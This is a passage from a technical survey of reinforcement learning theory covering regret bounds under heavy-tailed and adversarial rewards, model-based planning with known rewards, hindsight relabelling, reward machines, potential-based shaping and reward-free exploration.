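
where $\Gamma$ is again the largest number of next states that an action can lead to. In a deterministic MDP the variances are zero and $\Gamma=1$, which leaves $SA$. In the worst case $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is of order 1, and the main term becomes $\sqrt{SAK}$. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\mathcal V SAK}$ for MDPs with variance of order $\mathcal V$, so no algorithm can improve on the main term by more than logarithms.

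This result relies on the agent keeping estimates of the transitions. Zhou and colleagues' other algorithm stores only estimates of values, which takes less memory, but its regret in deterministic MDPs still grows like $K^{1/4}$. They suspect that algorithms of this kind share this limitation in general, because they mix old, inaccurate value estimates into new ones.

### When only the rewards or only the transitions are random

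When transitions are deterministic and rewards are noisy, the agent spends nearly all its time learning the rewards. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) studies this case with transitions that can differ at each step of the episode. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$, the agent needs on the order of $SAH^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. If it doesn't know the transitions, it can learn them in at most $SAH$ further episodes, because it only needs to visit each combination of state, action and step once.

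For 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2.4 million episodes for the rewards, ignoring constants, and at most 800 for the transitions. Assuming known rewards would therefore eliminate almost all the episodes needed in this setting.

If the transitions are random, the worst case rises to order $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or about 24 million in the example. Knowing the rewards no longer helps much in the worst case, because the MDPs in the lower-bound proof by Domingues and colleagues differ only in their transitions.

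Some MDPs are much easier. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, the number of times an agent must visit a state-action pair depends on how much worse the best path through that pair is than the best path overall. As with the levers, this number grows with the inverse square of the difference, but it stops growing once the difference is smaller than the permitted error. For example, a courier who can reach two side streets only by a long detour doesn't need to find out which one is slightly faster, because the detour already rules out both.

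Clear differences between actions also help reduce regret. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) explains that bounds using the margin between the best action and the others eventually grow much more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

### Why the ordinary average fails for heavy-tailed rewards

So far, every reward has had an upper limit. Prices in financial markets and delays in computer networks can have extreme values so often that the variance is infinite. Theorists describe such rewards by assuming only that

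$$\mathbb{E}\big[|X-\mu|^{1+\epsilon}\big]\le v$$

for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. In this context, $\epsilon$ describes the tail of the distribution and has nothing to do with the permitted error. When $\epsilon=1$, the variance is finite. When $\epsilon$ is smaller, the mean still exists, but the variance may not.

Even with a finite variance, the ordinary average can be unreliable. For example, a lever that pays 100,000 once in ten billion pulls and otherwise nothing has a mean of 0.00001 and a variance of about 1. The jackpot has about a one-in-a-million chance of arriving within the first 10,000 pulls, and if it does, the average after those pulls is 10. A confidence interval that may fail only one time in a million therefore has to extend about 10 on either side of the average.

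This is a serious problem for UCRL2, whose confidence intervals must hold for every state-action pair throughout learning. The algorithm's allowed failure probability shrinks over time. This hardly matters for bounded rewards, because the interval width depends only on the logarithm of that probability. But when rewards are heavy-tailed and the algorithm estimates their mean with the ordinary average, the width grows as a power of the inverse of that probability. Zhuang and Sui show that the reward intervals can then widen over time until the algorithm chooses actions almost at random.

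### Truncation and median-of-means

Zhuang and Sui use two estimators from robust statistics to solve this problem. The truncated mean replaces very large samples with zero before averaging. The threshold for the $t$-th sample is

$$\left(\frac{ut}{\log(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\epsilon)},$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}|X|^{1+\epsilon}$ and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For the jackpot lever, with $\epsilon=1$, $u=1$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, the threshold for the 10,000th sample is about 27, so a payment of 100,000 counts as zero. Discarding large samples pulls the estimate towards zero, but the rising threshold makes this error disappear over time. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error of the truncated mean after 10,000 samples is about 0.15 instead of 10.

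Median-of-means divides the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In the example, it would use 111 blocks of about 90 samples each. A single jackpot distorts one block's average but hardly affects the median. The median is far off only if about half of the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

Both estimators have an error of at most

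$$v^{1/(1+\epsilon)}\left(\frac{c\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on $\epsilon$. For the truncated mean, $u$ takes the place of $v$. When $\epsilon=1$, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for bounded rewards, so halving it takes four times as many samples. It takes 8 times as many when $\epsilon=0.5$ and about two million times as many when $\epsilon=0.05$. A robust estimator removes the damage from isolated extreme values, but it cannot make up for the lack of information in a very heavy-tailed sample.

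A related estimator produces optimism without a bonus. Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, work with losses, which the agent tries to minimise, so an optimistic estimate is too low. They split the samples into groups and divide each group's total by one more than its number of samples. For any non-negative loss, the resulting estimate is below the true mean with probability at least 1/13. With enough groups, at least one in 65 of these estimates is very likely to be below the mean, so the algorithm uses their 1/65 quantile. Its regret adapts to the variance, and it also works for unbounded losses with finite variance, though with much worse constants.

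Cassel and Rosenberg contrast their algorithm with earlier ones that take quantiles of a probability distribution over possible transitions. The earlier algorithms assume that the reward function is known, and extending them to unknown rewards requires strong prior knowledge of the reward distributions.

### Why the rewards eventually become the harder part

Zhuang and Sui put a robust estimator into UCRL2 and leave its transition intervals unchanged. The regret of the resulting algorithm, Heavy-UCRL2, is of order

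$$DS\sqrt{AT}+(SAT)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$$

over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms. As before, the transition intervals contribute the first term. The second comes from the reward intervals, which shrink like $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, so their sum over $N$ visits grows like $N^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$. Whenever $\epsilon$ is less than 1, this power is greater than 1/2, and the reward term eventually overtakes the transition term.

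With 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and $\epsilon=0.5$, the transition term is $400\sqrt T$ and the reward term $(80T)^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, they are equal after 100 million steps. Both terms overstate the difficulty of the problem, however. The lower bounds are of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for learning the transitions and

$$(SA)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}\,T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$$

for learning heavy-tailed rewards, and these are equal after only 80,000 steps.

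Zhuang and Sui derive the lower bound for heavy-tailed rewards from a bandit problem in which all levers pay the same jackpot with different probabilities. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and a gap of 0.1 between the means, the jackpot is 25, and the best lever pays it with probability 0.008 and the others with probability 0.004. With a gap of 0.01, the jackpot is 2,500 and the probabilities are 0.000008 and 0.000004. The best lever then pays once in 125,000 pulls on average, so the agent needs at least that many pulls to have a reasonable chance of seeing any difference. In general, the number of pulls needed grows as the gap to the power $-(1+\epsilon)/\epsilon$, which is the inverse cube in this example, compared with the inverse square for bounded rewards.

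An agent that knows the mean rewards can ignore the reward samples, so its regret returns to order $\sqrt T$. With heavy tails, knowing the mean rewards therefore changes the rate at which regret grows.

Zhuang and Sui tested their algorithms on two small artificial MDPs, SixArms and DoubleChain, with heavy-tailed rewards of infinite variance. Averaged over 30 runs, Heavy-UCRL2 and Heavy-Q-Learning, which sets overly large rewards to zero before updating its value estimates, earned more total reward than ordinary Q-learning and a method that samples plausible MDPs at random. The other two methods did better at first but settled on inferior policies before trying the best actions often enough.

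Zhuang and Sui added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards of a deep learning agent in the driving task MountainCar and compared three treatments over 24 runs. The agent with a truncation threshold that rose with experience quickly came close to the best policy. Agents with a fixed limit of 5 on the size of each reward, or no limit, got stuck with worse policies. Zhuang and Sui tuned both the fixed limit and the scale of the rising threshold, so the comparison does not depend on one arbitrary limit. However, all of their algorithms require a valid $\epsilon$ in advance.

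The result extends to MDPs with too many states for a table. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, in which $d$ known features describe each state-action pair and the mean rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. They prove a lower bound of order

$$dHK^{1/(1+\epsilon)}+d\sqrt{H^3K}$$

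and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithms. For large $K$, the first term, which comes from the rewards, is again the larger one.

The algorithm fits the rewards with a loss function that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of extreme samples. It avoids truncation because the guarantee for truncation depends on the size of the reward and not only on its spread. For example, a reward that is always 5 has no spread, but the truncation guarantee still allows for uncertainty in it.

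The dependence on $d$ is less certain than the dependence on $K$. Huang and colleagues base part of their lower bound on an earlier one for linear bandits, which are linear MDPs with a single step. Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, points out that the earlier construction uses noise that grows with $d$. If the noise stays constant as $d$ grows, that construction gives a lower bound of only $d^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ for $T$ rounds. Jamieson raises this to $d^{2\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$.

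### Rewards that change in every episode

In an adversarial MDP, the transitions stay the same, but an adversary may choose a new reward function $r_k$ for each episode $k$, so the mean reward can change between episodes, unlike the mean of a heavy-tailed reward. The adversary stands for anything the agent cannot model, such as delivery fees that change daily for reasons a courier doesn't know. The agent is supposed to collect these changing rewards, whereas with corrupted rewards it sees something other than the reward it is supposed to collect.

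No single policy is best for every episode, so regret needs a new definition. The standard choice compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K \big[\,V_k^{\pi}(s_1)-V_k^{\pi_k}(s_1)\,\big],$$

where $V_k^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the rewards of episode $k$. Comparing the agent with the best policy for each separate episode would ask too much. Suppose a fair coin decides in each of 10,000 episodes which of two levers pays 1. Someone who could foresee the tosses would earn 10,000, but any agent earns 5,000 on average. The lever that turns out to have paid more often earns about 5,040, so the regret is about 40. Low regret in an adversarial MDP therefore doesn't mean that the agent earns close to the maximum.

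The agent also has to randomise. If it chose levers by a deterministic rule, an adversary that knew the rule could always put the reward on the other lever. The agent would earn nothing, even though one of the two levers would have given the reward in at least half of the episodes. A common solution is to choose each lever with a probability that grows exponentially with the total reward it would have earned so far.

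The feedback after each episode also matters. With full information, the agent sees the whole function $r_k$, including the rewards of actions it didn't take. This resembles a known reward, except that the agent learns the function only after the episode ends. If the rewards never changed, the agent would know them completely after one episode. When they do change, the coin example shows that regret of order $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable even with full information.

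With bandit feedback, the agent sees only the rewards along its own path. It can correct for this by dividing each observed reward by the probability of reaching that state and action. If it had a 1% chance of getting there and received 0.5, it records 50. In episodes where it goes elsewhere, it records 0. These estimates are correct on average but noisy. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate the probability of reaching a state and action, so it has to divide by a cautious upper estimate.

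*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reviews the main results for these settings. In this literature, $S$ usually counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so the lower bound by Domingues and colleagues, $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in the earlier notation, becomes $H\sqrt{SAK}$. The table shows the main terms without logarithms. The last column compares them for 4 actions and 20 states at each of 10 steps ($S=200$).

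| Transitions | Rewards shown after the episode | Algorithm | Regret | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | All | O-REPS (2013) | $H\sqrt K$ | 1 |
| Known | Only those on the agent's path | O-REPS (2013) | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | 9 |
| Unknown | All | UC-O-REPS (2019) | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 400 |
| Unknown | All | VOPO with restarts (2026) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 89 |
| Unknown | Only those on the agent's path | UOB-REPS (2020) | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 400 |

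O-REPS optimises over the probabilities of visiting each state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the agent can solve the whole MDP as a single online optimisation problem. UC-O-REPS and UOB-REPS add confidence sets for unknown transitions.

In the example, an agent that knows the transitions has about 9 times as much regret if it sees only the rewards on its path. An agent that sees all rewards has at least 28 times as much regret if it doesn't know the transitions, according to the lower bound. Not knowing the transitions can therefore increase regret more than not seeing all the rewards, even when the rewards change in every episode.

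VOPO, the new algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues, updates the action probabilities separately in each state and adds a bonus based on how much the values of the actions vary. The bonus lets the proof use the fact that the variances along an episode sum to at most $H^2$, as in the refined version of UCBVI. When the transitions are unknown, the agent runs VOPO on its estimated transitions and restarts it whenever a visit count doubles.

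The proof for UCBVI doesn't carry over directly, because it compares the agent's estimates with a single optimal value function in every episode. With changing rewards, the agent may do much worse than the best fixed policy in some episodes and much better in others, and the proof can compare only their totals across episodes. Schlisselberg and colleagues get around this problem by requiring that the policy at each step depend only on information about that step and later ones.

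The regret bound is still a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound. They show that an algorithm for known transitions would close the gap if it had regret of order $H\sqrt K$ and satisfied this requirement. O-REPS has the right regret but doesn't satisfy the requirement, because it chooses its policy for all steps together. The complete bound for unknown transitions also includes a term of order $H^3S^2A$, which the main term in the example exceeds only after about 32 billion episodes.

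For larger state spaces, the known regret rates vary more. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lists regret of order $Hd\sqrt K$ for agents that see all rewards in MDPs whose transitions are a mixture of $d$ known ones. For linear MDPs in which the agent sees only its own rewards and has no simulator, it lists a 2021 bound that grows like $K^{14/15}$, only slightly slower than linearly in the number of episodes $K$.

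### Adapting to milder environments

Rewards in practice are rarely worst-case, but an agent may not know this in advance. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives algorithms for known transitions and bandit feedback that adapt to several kinds of easier environment. The agent predicts the next loss for each state and action, then corrects for its errors. In one version, the new prediction after each visit is three quarters of the old prediction plus one quarter of the observed loss. If the losses change slowly, the predictions are accurate and need little correction.

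With adversarial losses, the regret of this version is of order

$$\sqrt{SA\,\min\{L^*,\;HK-L^*,\;Q_\infty,\;V_1\}},$$

where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best fixed policy, $Q_\infty$ measures how widely the losses fluctuate, and $V_1$ measures how much they change from one episode to the next. In the worst case, this is no larger than the $\sqrt{HSAK}$ of O-REPS. If the losses never change, $V_1$ is zero and only smaller terms remain. If the losses are random but come from a fixed distribution, the regret depends on their variance. A second version predicts each loss with the plain average of past losses and achieves regret that grows only like a power of $\log K$ in that case, with a factor that also depends on the variance.

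*The best of both worlds* (2021) showed that an agent that doesn't know the transitions can combine logarithmic regret for mild losses with protection against adversarial ones. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to losses that are both heavy-tailed and adversarial. Its algorithms skip extremely large losses and correct for the resulting error. With known transitions, the regret is of order $K^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ against an adversary and $\log K$ for a fixed loss distribution. With unknown transitions, it is of order $K^{1/(1+\epsilon)}+\sqrt K$ and $(\log K)^2$, provided that the average loss doesn't become negative when the largest losses are left out. For $\epsilon<1$, the term that comes from the losses, $K^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$, again grows fastest.

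All of these algorithms rely on the transitions staying the same, so that experience from one episode is still useful in the next. If the adversary can also change the transitions, the regret may grow exponentially with the horizon, according to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). The regret grows more slowly with the horizon if the adversary controls the transitions at only a few fixed steps of each episode. The agent doesn't need to know which steps these are, but if it doesn't, its regret grows like $K^{2/3}$.

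## What an agent can do with the reward function's formula

The reward function's formula has uses that reward samples do not. The agent can use it to compute the reward of an imagined step, or of an old step under a new goal. If the agent can read the formula as code, it can also see the stages of the task. When rewards are bounded, knowing them barely reduces the worst-case regret in a tabular MDP, but most problems are easier than the worst case.

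### Planning with a learned model and an exact reward

Suppose a warehouse robot has spent a week delivering parcels to shelf A and now has to deliver them to shelf B. It knows that a parcel at the right shelf earns 1 and everything else earns 0. It can plan the new route in three steps:

1. Use the recorded moves to estimate where each action leads from each position.
2. Simulate possible routes with these estimates, and compute the reward of every imagined step from the formula.
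3. Follow the route with the highest total, record what happens and correct the estimates.

If the robot often passed shelf B during the first week, it may find the best route at the first attempt. A robot that relies on samples has never earned anything at shelf B, so it has no recorded reason to go there. Likewise, a robot that knows the penalty for falling down the stairs can avoid the stairs without ever having fallen, provided its model predicts which moves lead to them.

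An exact reward also removes one source of error. If each learned reward is off by up to 0.05, the estimated total for a 100-step route can be off by up to 5. Errors in the transition model remain, so the robot may still plan a route through a wall.

Theorists still use this division of labour to describe modern systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a coding agent that receives a reward function, learns about its environment and then follows the policy with the highest expected reward.

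### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two DeepMind programs show how well an agent can perform without the formula. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, and a neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which searches in a similar way but has to learn most of what AlphaZero gets from a simulator of the game.

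| Information used in the search | AlphaZero's source | MuZero's source |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Simulator | Learned model |
| The legal moves | Simulator, at every imagined position | Simulator, but only at the current position |
| The end of the game and its result | Simulator | Learned estimate of the position's value |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. So with enough training, a program can play equally well without using the rules or the outcome function in its search. MuZero still received a sampled reward, the result of each game it finished.

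The comparison between MuZero and AlphaZero does not isolate the value of knowing the outcome function, because MuZero lacked the transitions, the legal moves and the outcomes together. MuZero's networks also had 16 blocks of layers, while AlphaZero's had 20. In board games, MuZero did not train a separate reward prediction, because the only reward comes at the end and the value estimate already covers it. Schrittwieser and colleagues plot MuZero's progress against a single rating for AlphaZero, so readers cannot tell how many extra games MuZero needed. A cleaner test would keep the learned transitions and replace only the learned outcomes with exact ones.

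Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) ran both algorithms in one framework, *MiniZero*, and found that the better choice may depend on the game. Sharing a framework removes some differences in implementation, but the comparison still changes transitions and outcomes together.

MuZero learned to predict rewards in 57 Atari video games, where points can arrive at any time, and it beat the strongest earlier program in 42 of them. But a program cannot learn to predict points that it never scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get through a long series of obstacles to score, MuZero averaged 0 points, compared with about 4,750 for a human tester.

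### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent that knows how its reward depends on the goal can learn from attempts that failed to reach the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues demonstrate this with a row of bits in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. The reward is 0 for a step that produces the target and −1 for any other step.

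Suppose the row starts as 0000, the target is 1110 and the agent makes three moves:

| Action | Row afterwards | Reward for target 1110 | Reward for target 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1101 | −1 | 0 |

The attempt failed, and the third column doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. But the agent reached 1101, so it stores the attempt a second time as if 1101 had been the target and uses the formula to compute the last column. This second record contains a success. The agent's neural network takes both the current row and the target as inputs, so it can learn from many such records to flip the bits where the two differ.

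With 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, so an ordinary agent practically never sees a reward other than −1. In the experiment, the agent without relabelling solved the task for at most 13 bits, and the agent with relabelling solved it for up to 50.

The method needs a function that returns the reward for any state, action and goal. If a person judged each attempt instead, the agent would know how the attempt scored against the goal 1110 but not against 1101. The method also needs a learning algorithm that can use data gathered while pursuing another goal, and transitions that do not depend on the goal, as when flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the target is.

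Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up a box. The same learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Picking up the box also required starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. The best results came from relabelling each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. *GCHR* (2025) builds on this relabelling to learn from few samples.

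### Reward machines

Code for a reward often reveals how a task breaks down into stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues make these stages explicit with a reward machine, which is a finite automaton: a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. For the robot that has to deliver coffee without breaking a decoration, the machine is:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
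| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. Reaching the office earns 1 or 0 depending on what the robot did earlier, so it takes both the robot's location and the stage to determine the reward. The robot can treat each location-stage pair as one state of an ordinary MDP.

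After every move, the robot can also work out what would have happened in the other stage. Suppose it enters the office without coffee. An ordinary agent learns only that the move earned nothing. A robot with the reward machine also records that the move would have earned 1 if the robot had been carrying coffee, so it may already have learned the way to the office by the time it finds the coffee machine.

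Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated running robot that received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With the extra records, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the ordinary agent was no better than random after 30 million steps. The benefit was smaller in a second task, where the robot had to pass a series of points and received the reward only at the last one. The extra records for other stages rarely helped there, because the robot hardly ever got near the last point.

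A second method trains a separate policy for each change of stage. This worked best in the second running task, but it can produce shortsighted behaviour. The coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another one would make the whole route shorter, because the policy for getting coffee doesn't account for the next stage.

Reward machines can also improve regret bounds. With $Q$ stages, $O$ locations, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, an algorithm that treats every pair of stage and location as unrelated has regret of at least order $\sqrt{QOAHT}$ over $T$ steps. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) shows that an agent can avoid the dependence on $Q$ if it knows the machine, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of 4 in a task with 16 stages. This is consistent with the lower bounds for known rewards, because an agent that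 knows the machine also knows part of the transition function, namely how the stages change.

Later work extends the tasks that reward machines can express and automates their construction. A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot represent a task such as returning exactly as many boxes as the robot took. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses automata with a stack, a simple form of memory that lets them represent such tasks. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to build reward machines, and *RM-VLM* (2026) derives them from task descriptions in ordinary language and connects them to visual input. In *MLREF* (2026), language models design rewards by reusing modules.

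All these machines depend on the agent recognising the events. If the coffee robot mistakes a printer for the coffee machine, it will compute the wrong reward even though its automaton is correct. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) concerns agents that have to learn the reward machine itself, and so don't have the advantage of knowing the stages from the start.

### Adding a shaping term

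When rewards are rare, designers often add smaller ones along the way, but this can backfire. In an example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a bicycle loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, the bicycle earns 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It then gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so it earns more by repeating this forever than by finishing. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away, rode in circles around the starting point.

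Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential now brings a bonus, and moving back costs the bonus again. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the extra terms is

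$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term on the right disappears. It also vanishes in an endless run if $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. Shaping then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. Other changes to the reward, such as doubling it, have the same property.

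The coffee robot gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials from the reward machine alone, and with $\gamma=0.9$ they get −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 while it carries coffee and 0 at the end. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first move receives a bonus of 0.9, which seems to reward the breakage. Another robot takes one ordinary step, then reaches the coffee machine and then the office. Its bonuses are 0.09, 0 and 1, and their discounted sum is $0.09+0+0.81=0.9$. Both robots get the same total from shaping, but only the second also earns the real reward for the delivery.

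The condition on final states matters in practice. *PhysEDA* (2026) uses shaping in chip design, where every run starts with an empty layout and different choices lead to different final layouts. The sum of the extra terms depends on the final layout, so shaping can favour one layout over another unless the final potentials are zero or otherwise cancel out. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, whereas many current systems adjust their extra rewards during training.

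Even when the guarantee holds, shaping may not speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. It proves that adding a shaping term affects learning in the same way as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values. If the guess is too low, the agent may need exponentially many steps to find the goal even once. In the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping helped Q-learning on small grids but not in tasks with continuous states.

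The agent can use shaping without the reward formula, since it can add the extra term to each sampled reward. The formula helps the designer choose a potential, $\Phi$. Ideally, $\Phi$ would equal the optimal value function, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead, but computing that function also requires the transitions. For an open grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. This is a good estimate of the optimal value only because the grid has no walls.

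### A maze with a known goal

Suppose the agent is in a maze and knows which square earns the reward, but not where the corridors lead. The route to the goal has 20 forks. At each fork, one branch continues and the other is a dead end that ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random reaches the goal about once in a million episodes. An agent that remembers the dead ends needs at most 21 episodes, because each failure rules out one branch. But an agent that doesn't know where the goal is can explore in the same way, so it also needs at most 21.

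Knowing the formula doesn't help here because the agent lacks the information to use it. It cannot plan a route through corridors it has never seen. Relabelling teaches it to return to squares it has already reached, and *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the distance to the goal. A reward machine would have only one stage, so it would not divide the task into smaller steps. A potential based on distance might even draw the agent into a dead end that stops just behind the goal.

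The dungeon game NetHack poses the same problem on a larger scale. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a program can easily detect whether a player has won, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from.

The formula becomes useful once the agent has explored the corridors. If the goal then moves to another square, an agent that knows the new reward function can plan the shortest route immediately. An agent that learns the reward only from samples has to search the maze for the goal again, even though it has a complete map.

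## Exploring before the reward is revealed

A robot that has mapped a warehouse can plan a delivery as soon as someone tells it where the parcel goes. How accurate the map must be depends on whether the robot has to be ready for a few deliveries chosen in advance or for any possible delivery.

Jin and colleagues turn this into a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays $K$ episodes and records its states and actions, but it receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives the formula of a reward function $r$ and has to compute a policy $\hat\pi_r$ from its records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the same records must be good enough for every reward function at once:

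$$V^*(s_1;r)-V^{\hat\pi_r}(s_1;r)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } r.$$

The sample complexity is the number of exploration episodes $K$.

Designers often revise a reward function many times before the agent behaves as they want, and collecting new data after each revision would be wasteful. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of recommendation systems in which users' feedback arrives long after the recommendation.

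### Every reward or a fixed list

The guarantee above defines reward-free exploration. It covers even a reward function that an adversary designs after seeing the agent's data. Li, Yan and colleagues use the name reward-agnostic exploration for a less demanding task, in which the reward functions come from a list fixed independently of the data, with length at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. The agent still sees none of these functions while it explores.

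Many authors use "task-agnostic" as a synonym for "reward-free", but the term originally described a setting where the agent gets less information. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020), the agent explores first and then receives reward samples for the steps it recorded, but never the reward function itself.

### Learning to reach every state

The algorithm by Jin and colleagues replaces the missing reward with artificial ones:

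1. Choose a state and a step of the episode. Give the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and let it learn for a fixed number of episodes. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to get there.
2. Keep all the policies the agent used, but make them choose a random action once they reach the target.
3. Repeat this for every state and step, and put all the policies into one pool.
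4. Draw policies from the pool at random, play each for one episode and record what happens.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies.
6. When the reward function arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated transitions, for example by repeating the Bellman update as in Sam's weekend problem.

With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 1,000 targets, one for each state at each step. A policy drawn from the pool aims at any given target with probability 1/1,000, and on arrival it chooses any given action with probability 1/4. Suppose the learned policies reach their targets at least half as often as the best possible ones. Each action at each target then appears in the records at least 1/8,000 as often as the best policy for that target could reach it. If some policy can reach a room in 40% of episodes, the agent records each action there at least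 once every 20,000 episodes on average. In general, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the fraction is $1/(2SAH)$.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability above a threshold $\lambda$. Being wrong about such a state loses at most $H$ in reward, with probability at most $\lambda$. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, so the total expected loss is at most $\lambda SH^2$. Setting $\lambda=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ limits this loss to $\varepsilon/2$. In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy would reach it in more than one episode in 40,000 on average.

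States just above the threshold also need less data than the rest, because an error there rarely matters. The hard part is learning to reach them. With an ordinary regret bound, it would take on the order of $1/\lambda^2$ episodes to learn a policy that reaches such a state about as often as possible. Jin and colleagues therefore use Zanette and Brunskill's algorithm, whose regret is smaller when even the best policy earns little. It needs on the order of $1/\lambda$ episodes, which is 40,000 times fewer at the threshold in the example.

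With the resulting data, the agent can estimate the value of every policy to within $\varepsilon$, whatever the reward function is. It may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ each, so the chosen policy's value is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best, plus any planning error.

### Exploring in a single run

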